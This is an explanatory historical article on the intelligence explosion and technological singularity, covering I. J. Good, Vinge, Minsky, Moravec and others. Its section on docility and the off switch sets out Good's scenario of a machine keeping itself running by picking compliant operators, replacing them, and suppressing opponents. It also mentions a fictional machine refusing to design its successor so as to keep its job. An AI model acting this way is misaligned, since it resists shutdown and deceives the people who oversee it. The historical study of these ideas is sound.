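# The intelligence explosion and the technological singularity in the 1970s and 1980s

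## What do "intelligence explosion", "singularity" and "cybernetics" mean?

The intelligence explosion and the technological singularity are ideas about what would happen if something more intelligent than any human came to exist. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which intelligent machines design more intelligent machines, which do the same in turn. The technological singularity is the transition that follows the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction author, gave it that name in the early 1980s, and other writers have since used the term for any overwhelming acceleration of technology.

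Cybernetics, the oldest of the three, is a field of research rather than a prediction. It dates from the 1940s and studies control and communication in animals, machines and societies. Its central idea is feedback, a loop in which the results of a process affect the process itself. An intelligence explosion would be a feedback loop, which is one reason the subjects are easy to confuse.

Four authors stand behind most of the growth arguments of the period:

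- Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist and cyberneticist at the University of Illinois, published a half-joking formula in 1960 that gives the world an infinite population in 2026.
- I. J. Good, a British mathematician and statistician, described the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper that grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963.
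- Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000. By his own later account, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes, he first said "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. A short piece in the magazine *Omni* followed in January 1983.
- Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of the mathematics of machine learning, worked out in 1985 how fast artificial intelligence might improve once machines did the research, and got a formula that reaches infinity at a finite date.

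Norbert Wiener's book *Cybernetics* (1948) came before all of them. A remark about a "singularity" in history, which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam connected with John von Neumann, appeared in print in 1958. Vinge covered the whole subject again at greater length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the essay that introduced many later readers to it.

### Three claims under one name

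By an "ultraintelligent machine", Good meant one that would be far better than "any man however clever" at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued that such a machine could design better machines, which would in turn be more skilled at designing machines.

Accelerating progress is the claim that technology as a whole advances faster and faster, whatever the cause. It does not depend on intelligent machines. In *Mindsteps to the Cosmos* (August 1983), the astronomer Gerald Hawkins identified a handful of great changes in human outlook, which he linked to inventions such as writing, printing and the telescope, and fitted an equation to the shrinking intervals between them. The equation put the next changes in 2021, 2045 and 2051, and all the remaining ones between then and 2053, the limit of the series. Hawkins published this end date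 seven months after Vinge's *Omni* piece and based it only on the spacing of past inventions.

The unpredictability claim is that people cannot foresee events once minds greater than theirs shape them. It concerns what people can know, not how fast change happens. Vinge came to it partly through his work as a novelist. In *Omni* he complained that the singularity "makes realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible". To set a story more than a century ahead, he argued, an author now had to include a nuclear war in the intervening years to keep the world recognisable to readers.

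Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. Technology might accelerate for decades because more people do research with better instruments, while humans still do all the designing. Machines might design their successors but take twenty years over each one; AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, notes that self-improvement could be gradual, at least at the start. An ordinary war can make the future unforeseeable. A person can also accept the unpredictability claim only partly. Good asked "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" about the later machines, but a page or two later he estimated the first one's value in pounds sterling.

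According to AISafety.info, different versions of the "singularity" have stressed the rate of acceleration, the self-improvement loop, or the unknowability of strongly superhuman minds, and AI alignment researchers now rarely use the term. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction defines it as the point at which technological innovation radically transforms society, and especially the point at which artificial general intelligence outpaces human intelligence. The broader sense was in print by April 1989, little more than six years after the *Omni* piece. In a story by M. Stiegler in the magazine *Analog*, a speaker explains Singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up will overwhelm people. The speaker credits the idea to "Vernor and Vinge", as if Vernor Vinge were two people. One story is weak evidence of how the public understood the word.

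Vinge's own usage was narrower than that because it always required greater-than-human intelligence, but wider than Good's because that intelligence did not have to be a machine. In 1993 he listed four ways it might arrive: computers that are "awake", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He grouped the networks and interfaces under intelligence amplification, which means making people effectively more intelligent, alone or with machines, instead of building a separate artificial mind. For example, he thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Good had also expected people and machines working closely together to perform the best intellectual feats until someone built an ultraintelligent machine.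 An intelligence explosion is therefore one way to reach a technological singularity, or one account of what happens after it begins, and the two terms are not synonyms.

### Singularities in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or stops behaving well. The standard example is 1/*x*, which equals 10 at *x* = 0.1, 100 at 0.01, and 1,000 at 0.001, and has no value at zero.

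If time takes the place of *x*, the result is a growth curve that goes to infinity at a particular date. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles in the first ten years. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so the quantity reaches 4 after twenty years and 8 after thirty, and it is finite at every date. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks as the quantity grows. The formula 20/(20 − *t*), with *t* in years, also starts at 1 and reaches 2 after ten years, but it reaches 4 after fifteen and 8 after seventeen and a half. It grows without limit as *t* approaches 20, and a date at which this happens is called a finite-time singularity.

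A formula can give an infinite value without anything in the world becoming infinite. For example, if an idealised ball loses the same fraction of its energy at every bounce, the bounces come faster and faster, and the equations fit infinitely many of them into a finite time. A real ball comes to rest after finitely many bounces. A physicist can still use the singular date to estimate roughly when the bouncing ends, but the equations don't describe what happens then.

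In physics, a singularity is a breakdown in the geometry of spacetime or in some other basic physical structure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009). By the most widely accepted criterion, the sign of a singularity is a path through spacetime that ends and cannot be extended, so that a traveller following it would reach the end after a finite time. A black hole is a region from which nothing can escape, not even light, and it typically has a singularity at its centre. Many physicists think the singularity shows that general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, fails there. Others hope it points to real phenomena unlike anything yet observed.

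In *Omni*, Vinge compared the coming change to a black hole, calling it "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The comparison draws on two separate facts, that nobody outside can see in and that the theory breaks down at the centre. Ten years later he emphasised the failure of theory, writing of a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Neither version requires any quantity to become infinite. Von Foerster's and Solomonoff's formulas do reach infinity, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. A reader who sees only the word "singularity" cannot tell whether the writer means that a curve goes to infinity or that foresight fails, and many arguments about the idea switch between the two meanings.

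### What Ulam reported of von Neumann

The earliest well-known use of "singularity" for human history is weakly sourced. John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who did basic work on quantum theory, game theory and computing, died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a long obituary for the American Mathematical Society, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled one conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

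This is a second-hand account, and von Neumann could not correct it because it appeared in his obituary. Ulam gives no date or place for the conversation and does not name anyone else who took part. He uses no quotation marks, although in the previous sentence he quotes von Neumann directly on how humanity's interests might change.

Ulam's first draft, which he sent to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer on 30 December 1957 with an apology for writing it in haste, already contains the sentence about the singularity (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958). Ulam revised other phrases before publication but left this one alone, so the wording was not an editor's. Oppenheimer replied on 9 January that he "would not change a word", but he was praising the article and did not confirm the conversation it reports.

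Ulam could easily have supplied the phrase "essential singularity" himself. Von Neumann certainly knew the term, but so did Ulam, who was fond of mathematical metaphors. On the next page he compares von Neumann's political forecasts to "a sort of analytic continuation", the technique by which mathematicians extend a function past the region where they first defined it. "Essential singularity" has a strict meaning in the theory of complex functions. As *x* approaches zero, the function 1/*x* grows in size towards infinity, but near an essential singularity a function has no limit, finite or infinite. For example, *e* raised to the power 1/*x* rises to infinity as *x* approaches zero from the positive side and falls to zero from the negative side. Taken strictly, the phrase would describe a history that has no limiting state, not even an infinite one, so it would not fit a simple runaway growth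 curve.

Ulam had known von Neumann for about twenty-five years, and there is no reason to doubt the gist of his account. But he may not have reported the exact words, so "essential" is weak evidence of what von Neumann meant. The sentence links accelerating progress to a break in human affairs but doesn't mention intelligent machines. When Vinge later quoted it, he took von Neumann to mean ordinary technical progress.

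### Feedback, negative and positive

Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) gave the field its name and, in the subtitle, its usual definition, "control and communication in the animal and the machine". Wiener derived the word from the Greek for steersman, in a passage that documenta's *cybernetics or control and communication in the animal and machine* reproduces. He chose it partly in honour of the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, whose 1868 article on governors he regarded as the first significant paper on feedback. A governor holds an engine at a steady speed. When the engine runs too fast, spinning weights swing outward and close the steam valve, which slows the engine.

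A household thermostat works the same way. Suppose the owner sets it to 20 degrees. When the room cools to 19, the switch closes and the heater comes on. When the room warms to 21, the switch opens and the heater goes off. This is negative feedback, in which a system's output reduces the change that produced it. "Negative" refers to the direction of the response, not to a fault.

In positive feedback, the output enlarges the change that produced it. This happens, for example, when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker. The microphone picks up a small noise, the loudspeaker plays it louder, the microphone picks that up too, and within a second or so the noise becomes a howl.

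Whether positive feedback runs away depends on how much of the signal each trip round the loop returns. If every trip returns 1.1 times the previous sound, fifty trips multiply it by about 117. If every trip returns only 0.9 times, about half of one per cent is left after fifty trips, and the noise dies out. Even the howl stops growing when the amplifier reaches full power.

An intelligence explosion is a positive feedback loop in the ability to design intelligent machines. Like microphone feedback, it runs away only if each generation of machines passes on more design ability than it received. If every generation improves on the last by the same factor and takes the same time, growth is exponential and never becomes infinite at a finite date. A finite-time singularity requires more, for instance that each generation takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before. Vinge's 1993 essay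 describes superhuman minds creating still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale", which suggests that each generation takes less time, but it then calls the process "an exponential runaway". On the strict definitions, improvement by a constant factor in ever shorter generations is faster than exponential.

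## How did I. J. Good argue for an intelligence explosion?

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, predicted in 1951 that once machines began to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He added that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Luke Muehlhauser quotes both remarks in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe. Turing had described how machines might improve by learning, but Good, who had worked with him on codebreaking during the war, proposed a different mechanism, in which a machine designs its own successor. In later papers, Good cited a book review he published in 1951 as an early source for the idea.

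### The argument step by step

The best-known version takes up a few sentences of the 1965 paper. With one missing step filled in, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, leaving human intelligence far behind.
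5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good did not write out step 4. He went directly from the better machines to an explosion that would "unquestionably" follow.

Steps 1 and 2 show that the machine designs better than any human, but they don't quite show that it can design something better than itself. Since people built the first machine, a better designer with the same resources should be able to build something better than that machine. The weak point is that Good compared the machine with "any man however clever", and large machines are the work of many people. A machine that designs better than any single engineer might not design better than a whole industry, at least until there are many copies of it.

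Good's argument assumes that a first ultraintelligent machine exists, and his reasons for expecting one were rougher than the rest of the argument. In August 1962 the computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent machine at double the cost, though he gave no calculation to support that figure.

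He also answered an objection from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment.

### Why "better" is not enough

Good's passage does not prove that an intelligence explosion would happen, because he never showed that each machine would improve on the last by enough to keep the process going. A writer for Gizmodo nevertheless called it "a simple and elegant proof".

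Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine has a design ability of 100 on some scale, and its first redesign adds 10 points. Let every later gain be *r* times the gain before it. If *r* is 0.8, the gains are 10, 8, 6.4, 5.12 and so on. For any *r* other than 1, the total gain after *n* redesigns is

10 + 10*r* + 10*r*² + … + 10*r*ⁿ⁻¹ = 10(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*)

When *r* is below 1, *r*ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 10/(1 − *r*). For *r* = 0.8 that is 50 points, so the machines never get past 150. When *r* is above 1, *r*ⁿ grows without limit, and so does the total. When *r* is exactly 1, each redesign adds another 10 points, so ability grows steadily but does not explode.

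| Redesigns | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 5 | 134 | 150 | 174 |
| 10 | 145 | 200 | 360 |
| 20 | 149 | 300 | 1,967 |
| Unlimited | approaches 150 | no limit | no limit |

Every machine in the table is better than the one before it, so step 3 holds in all three columns, but only the last column shows an explosion.

A finite total can still be large. At *r* = 0.99 the gains add up to 1,000 points, which would take the machines to eleven times their starting ability. Human intelligence could fall far behind even without a runaway in the strict sense. There is no reason to expect *r* to stay fixed in reality. It might fall as redesigns used up the easy improvements, or rise as better designers found improvements that nobody had thought of, and Good's premises do not determine which would happen.

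### The versions of 1959 and 1962

Good had already described an "explosion" in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), an IBM research report that grew out of a lecture he gave in December 1958. Most of the report concerns the perceptron, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's design for a simple artificial neural network that learns to sort patterns. Good described the explosion on the last page of the text. Once people had built a machine that was "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could use it to design an even better one. Machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work.

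For machines to keep designing better machines, the first one needs only to be good enough at design, which is a weaker requirement than ultraintelligence. It could still be hopeless at law or poetry. Good's 1965 definition of ultraintelligence simplifies the argument, since a machine that surpasses people at everything must surpass them at design, but it also requires a much more capable machine at the start.

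In the 1959 report, Good also argued that it was especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary general-purpose computers, a recommendation he left out of the 1965 paper. He suspected that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a "critical size". If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He thought simulation would lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt.

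Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good gave his fullest account of how people might build the first machine. He noted that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of which were spent in human form. He reasoned that most of the difficulty might therefore lie in matching the inborn potential of a small lizard, which cannot play draughts. Moving from the lizard to a baby would cost many times as much, but going on to "the baby Newton and better" would add only a small percentage. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine".

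The cost estimates are guesses, and they depend on the assumption that how long evolution took to produce an ability indicates how hard it will be to engineer. But the sequence is more concrete than anything in the 1965 paper. In particular, the machine has to learn how it was built before it can improve on its own design.

Good explained in an endnote that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This definition requires scientific progress to be far faster than in the past, but it does not require growth without limit. Machines could meet it for years even if their gains eventually died away.

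Good also considered that an explosion might not happen. Machine intelligence might have a "ceiling", so that computers would be extremely useful for retrieving information and could translate languages or write music, but without much inspiration. The main hope of an explosion would then lie with specially bred men and women, who might find a way through the ceiling for machines as well. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. In another endnote he wondered whether a brain above a certain size might become impossible to organise, as businesses and countries sometimes do. He preferred simpler explanations for the limits of the human brain, for example that a larger head would make people top-heavy.

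In brackets at the end of the essay, one of the anthology's editors added a sharper objection, that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make appreciable progress on them. The editor was thinking of psychical research, but if designing minds were as intractable, the gains from each redesign would shrink and *r* would fall below 1.

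In the essay, Good wanted the world to end up with only one of these "oracles", under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he presumed that the machines would meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and decide to connect themselves into a single machine. He didn't explain why machines built and instructed by rival governments would agree to this.

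### Why most of the 1965 paper is about the brain

Good discusses the intelligence explosion in less than a page of a paper that runs to more than fifty. Most of the rest is about memory, meaning and nerve cells. When Virginia Tech reissued the paper in 2005, the abstract consisted of Good's opening lines, which discuss human survival and then the brain, and don't contain the phrase "intelligence explosion".

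On Good's argument, people have to work out how to build only the first ultraintelligent machine, because such machines would design all the later ones. Good thought building the first would require a better understanding of the brain, human thought, or both. He expected it to contain a vast artificial neural network, which an instructor would teach much as one teaches a child, with positive and negative reinforcement. Computers might switch a million times faster than neurons, but the human cortex has about five billion neurons working at the same time. He guessed that only a machine with millions of units operating at once could match the cortex in recalling memories.

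Good took his theory of the brain from the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb, who had proposed in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949) that a thought corresponds to the activity of a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that act together. In Good's version, an assembly stays active for up to about half a second and largely suppresses the others, so that one assembly dominates at a time. An assembly often stands for a word or a familiar phrase. A sentence lasting ten seconds would therefore be a chain of about twenty assemblies.

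Good added the idea of subassemblies, which are smaller, more tightly connected groups within an assembly. When an assembly tires and breaks up, its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds, and help determine which assembly fires next. Two assemblies that share many subassemblies are strongly associated, so one tends to activate the other.

Good's example was the mathematician A. C. Aitken, who could recite several hundred digits of pi. Suppose Aitken's brain has one assembly for each of the ten digits. In 3.14159265, the first 1 comes before a 4 and the second before a 5, so the latest digit alone cannot determine the next one. But each digit leaves subassemblies that fade at different rates, and together these record which digits came recently and in what order. The traces of 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6 would together activate the assembly for 5.

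The theory also gave Good a reason to think that an ultraintelligent machine would need to handle meaning. If every proposition could be worded in a hundred ways, a machine that stored meanings would need one link to associate two propositions, while a machine that stored wordings would need 10,000, because each wording of the first proposition would need a link to each wording of the second.

Good admitted that the theory was speculative, and many of its numbers were guesses. The explosion argument does not depend on the theory, since it would work however the first machine was built. The theory bears on whether people could build that machine, though Good thought spending more money could partly make up for a lack of understanding. He suggested that a well-designed machine with a billion components might reach ultraintelligence through education, and so might a much more carelessly designed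 one with ten thousand times as many.

### Why he thought survival depended on it

The 1965 paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good defends this claim only a few pages later, when he discusses what the machine would be worth.

Good started from another author's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. An ultraintelligent machine would by definition be worth far more. Good suggested a value of one "megakeynes", a million times as much, because the machine would give humanity "a good chance of surviving indefinitely". He doubted that anyone would spend more than about a "millikeynes", or 100 million pounds, on building it. That is a billionth of a megakeynes, so on these figures even a one-in-a-billion chance of success would be enough to justify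 the spending.

That calculation works only if the machine's value is positive, and Good conceded that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant. If disaster were as likely as rescue, and as large, the expected value would be zero and there would be no case for spending the money.

He was also vague about what humanity needed rescuing from. He wrote that the machines might solve the social problems they created, along with those created by "microbes and men", and in 1962 he had expected them to greatly advance medicine and give useful political advice. He seems to have had disease and human conflict in mind. But he never compared those dangers with the danger from the machines, so the rest of the paper does little to support the conviction in its opening sentence.

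### Docility and the off switch

Good's condition that the machine be docile applies only to his claim that it would be the last invention people need to make. If the machine were not docile, the explosion would still happen, but people would have to find another way to control the result. Vinge kept the condition when he quoted the passage in his 1993 essay, which also circulates online as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*.

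This condition is odd because it relies on the machine to tell people how to control it. People could trust that advice only if the machine were already cooperative, since an uncooperative machine could give bad advice. Good had been more direct in 1959, when he wrote that the outcome could be a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race". He thought the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", but he did not say how to do this.

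In another warning from 1951, which Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing imagined a cruder safeguard: people could keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Even then, he thought, humans as a species would feel greatly humbled.

Good explained why the switch might fail in "Some Future Social Repercussions of Computers" (1970), which *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes. The machine could begin by recommending its own operators, choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and advise paying them well. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and eventually, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

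For most of this sequence, the machine needs only to give advice that people have reason to take, and it needs no physical power of its own. Each early recommendation looks harmless, and by the time anyone wants to use the switch, nobody loyal to humans is near it. The scenario assumes that the machine would try to stay on. Good concluded that people should watch the "motivation" of machines, as they should with politicians.

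In the 1970 paper, Good also called for an association to study the subject. He argued that even a small chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon deserved attention because the effects, good or bad, would be enormous. He hoped for a thorough discussion of the implications and safeguards by 1980.

In the same paper, Good considered a world in which machines had replaced people altogether. The machines' society might carry on in a complex and interesting way, but if machines cannot be conscious, it would be "only a zombie world", with nobody there to take an interest. He gave such a world a value of zero, and gave a negative value to many past human societies, in which a few people lived in luxury and most lived in misery.

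In "Ethical Machines" (1982), Good turned to what a well-motivated machine should value. He observed that philosophers had worked on ethics for 2,500 years and were nowhere near a solution, and he asked whether people had to solve these problems before they could design an adequate ethical machine. He did not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it for the answers. People would then have to switch on the machine before they could specify its ethics, and trust its answers about what those ethics should have been.

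## Who else expected machines to improve themselves, and on what grounds?

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote about self-improving programs in September 1966, a year after Good's paper. Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints the passage. Minsky wrote that a program would need at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems, and some ability to recognise an improvement, before it could improve itself substantially. He saw no inherent reason a machine could not have both. A program with a model of its own workings could then treat self-improvement as another problem to solve.

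Minsky admitted that the programs of 1966 could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Once programs had "a genuine capacity for self-improvement", he expected "a rapid evolutionary process" to begin. Such programs could fall well short of ultraintelligence, like the "good enough" machine in Good's 1959 report. Like Good, Minsky gave no reason why each improvement should make the next one easier.

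The second condition is also harder to meet than it looks. A chess program can test a change to itself by playing a few hundred games against its old version, but nobody has an equally quick test for whether a change has made a program more intelligent in general. A program with a bad test could make itself worse while its scores went up.

### The *Life* quotation and the 1984 afterword

The most famous prediction attributed to Minsky comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article of 20 November 1970 about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted him as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. According to the quotation, the machine would begin to educate itself, reach genius level within a few months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months later. Darrach also reported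 that researchers on Minsky's project at MIT thought a computer that could program computers would fairly soon lead to one that could design and build a far more intelligent computer, "and so on indefinitely".

Minsky denied making the prediction. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts, cites two historians of the field, Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, who report that Minsky wrote a rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said the quotation was "made up". Darrach described watching the robot push a block off a platform, but Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the robot project, told McCorduck that the team had never demonstrated anything to Darrach. Darrach also misspelt the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

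Minsky made optimistic predictions elsewhere, so his denial does not show that he was cautious. Muehlhauser also quotes him as saying in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and as writing in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The idea of a rapid take-off after some threshold fits his 1966 passage, but the dates of three to eight years rest only on Darrach's word, which is not enough to attribute them to Minsky. Even if the quotation were accurate, a machine could educate itself quickly without changing its own design.

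Darrach wrote that other researchers found the timetable a little wishful and often said "give us 15 years", but that all of them agreed such a machine would come. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field suggests more disagreement about the date than he described. About 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within twenty years, and 42 per cent thought it would take more than fifty.

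Minsky (1984) returned to self-improvement in the "Society of Mind" version of his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's *True Names*. He predicted that people would stop writing programs step by step and would instead express what they wanted, perhaps through gestures or examples, leaving large programs to write the code. He saw a danger in this, because a servant with more freedom to choose the means has more ways to misinterpret the goal, and because people are less clear about their own wishes than they like to believe.

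Minsky wrote that the "ultimate risk" would come when people designed goal-achieving programs that would make themselves more and more powerful. People would be tempted to do this partly to avoid working out what they wanted. With machines that powerful, "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for them to put their goals ahead of human ones. In 1966 he had presented self-improvement as something programs were not yet smart enough to do, but in 1984 he presented it as something people might choose to build and then regret. He gave neither a date nor a speed. The printed wording may differ, since the web version "was considerably revised", according to a note on another online copy, *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*.

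### Moravec's argument from computing power

The roboticist Hans Moravec reached similar conclusions from a different starting point. While working on computer vision as a doctoral student at Stanford in the 1970s, he decided that AI was progressing slowly because its computers were about a million times too weak. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) estimated the shortfall in two ways.

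Moravec began with vision. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds to apply one simple operation, such as subtracting the local average brightness, to a picture of a million pixels. He estimated that the human visual system performs 10,000 such operations every second, because the visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one operation, and the eye handles about ten images a second. By that estimate, the PDP-10 was 1.6 million times too slow (10,000 × 160). He reduced this figure to 100,000 because a computer might not need to apply every operation to every part of every picture.

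His other estimate covered the whole brain. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch between firing and not firing about a thousand times a second. That makes 40 trillion binary changes a second, roughly a million times the PDP-10's maximum on a comparable measure.

Moravec then noted that the cost of an electronic function had fallen tenfold every five years since about 1950. He expected the new market for microprocessors to bring a hundredfold fall in the next five years, followed by the usual tenfold fall in the five after that. In 1976, a million dollars bought about a thousand small computers, each somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. After a thousandfold fall, the same money would buy the equivalent of a million of them, and the hardware for human-level intelligence would be within reach by about 1986.

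This argument does not cover who would write the programs. Moravec thought the programs might be easier to write than people assumed, because evolution had produced intelligent animals independently among the vertebrates and among the relatives of the octopus. He also compared AI with flight. An aircraft with little power needs an almost perfect design to fly, but one with plenty of power can fly with a crude design that engineers improve later. Faster computers would likewise let researchers try crude methods and keep those that worked.

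John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and one of the founders of AI, disagreed within weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that the AI ideas of the time were sure to produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. He thought existing computers could probably reach it if someone programmed them well enough, but accepted that the shortest path might include Moravec's million-fold increase. Moravec had claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, and McCarthy called this "simply false".

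McCarthy supported the objection with Moravec's own figures. If seeing consists of applying a thousand operations to a picture, at 160 seconds each, a PDP-10 should fully analyse one picture in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. A newer model would need about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If he had known how to do vision by brute force, he could have shown a program that saw correctly but very slowly. He had no such program, so speed was not the only thing missing.

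Moravec redid the calculation for his book *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, starts with the retina, the thin sheet of cells at the back of the eye, because researchers understood it better than any other major part of the nervous system. A million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports about ten results a second. In computer vision, producing one comparable result took at least 100 instructions. Then:

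1,000,000 fibres × 10 results × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second

Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by 10,000 to get one for the whole brain. He chose that factor as a compromise, because the brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume. The result was 10 trillion instructions a second, about 10,000 times the power of a Cray 2, then the fastest commercial supercomputer, and about a million times the power of a desk computer.

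The compromise has a limited effect on the forecast because computing costs were falling so quickly. Moravec's chart of these costs since 1900 showed a thousandfold fall every twenty years, or a halving about every two years. Scaling by neuron count instead of volume changes the estimate for the brain a hundredfold, but at that rate costs fall a hundredfold in about thirteen years. On his figures, a supercomputer would match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, later raised the estimate for the brain to 100 trillion by scaling by volume.

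In his retina calculation, Moravec assumed that the rest of the brain does the same kind of work as the retina, only more of it, and that a fast enough computer will eventually get suitable programs. An error in these assumptions would do more damage than an error in the numbers. By 1989 he had admitted that existing AI programs had no common sense, but he expected robotics to supply it step by step, much as evolution had developed animal minds.

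None of these projections needs machines that redesign themselves, because they extend a trend that human engineers had produced. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978), Moravec argued that once machines were as clever as people, they could work as programmers and engineers on their own software and hardware, making each generation smarter and more cost-effective than the last. He expected a weaker form of this loop before then, in which inefficient programs would help researchers improve those same programs. In *Mind Children*, as quoted in organism.earth's collection *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s*, he forecast that machines would eventually handle "their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help".

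Moravec explicitly calculated when human-level hardware would arrive, but offered almost no calculations for what would follow. In his account, machines would replace humans even if self-improvement were slow, because they would be cheaper to produce and maintain, and could work in space, where keeping people alive is expensive.

### Drexler's automated engineers and Schwartz's doubts

*Engines of Creation* (1986), by the American engineer K. Eric Drexler, is mainly about nanotechnology, particularly "assemblers", hypothetical molecular machines that would build objects by placing molecules precisely. In its chapter on artificial intelligence, Drexler separated technical AI, which would deal with the physical world, from social AI, which would deal with people and might pass for human in conversation. Automated engineering needs only technical AI, because a program can propose a design, simulate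 it, and keep the better versions without understanding people.

Engineers already used computers to check circuits and lay out chips, and Drexler expected programs to gradually take over more of the work. Assemblers would then allow much faster hardware. He suggested that a device with the structure of a brain but much faster components might think about a million times faster than a person. At that speed, it would do a year of an engineer's thinking in about half a minute.

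Because that speed comes from the hardware, a machine that never changed its own programs would still produce designs at an enormous rate. Drexler's argument therefore does not depend on an intelligence explosion, though he did expect design systems to help produce better computers and better design systems, a feedback loop like Good's. The million-fold gain applies only to thinking and simulation, and does not shorten any physical tests that a design depends on.

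Jacob "Jack" Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist at New York University, was much less impressed by the state of AI. In his 1987 encyclopedia article *The Limits of Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that the field had found no general method for turning large amounts of disorganised information into useful knowledge. Its successes depended on techniques that people had tailored to particular problems. General search ran into combinatorial explosion. With ten choices at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences to examine, and a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead.

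Yet Schwartz thought that if people could create artificial intelligence at all, the first successes might well lead quickly to superintelligences that explored scientific and engineering alternatives far faster than humans, with vast effects on economics and history. He emphasised how fast such machines would work and did not rely on each machine designing the next. Schwartz was a critic who saw little sign of general intelligence in existing programs, so his article suggests that such views did not depend entirely on optimism about the field.

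### What happened when programs worked on themselves

Researchers had already tried small versions of what Minsky described. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. The program compared the current situation with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an action that would reduce it. Someone who wants to get a child to nursery school, for example, sees that the difference is one of distance and thinks of the car. If the car won't start, starting it becomes a new goal.

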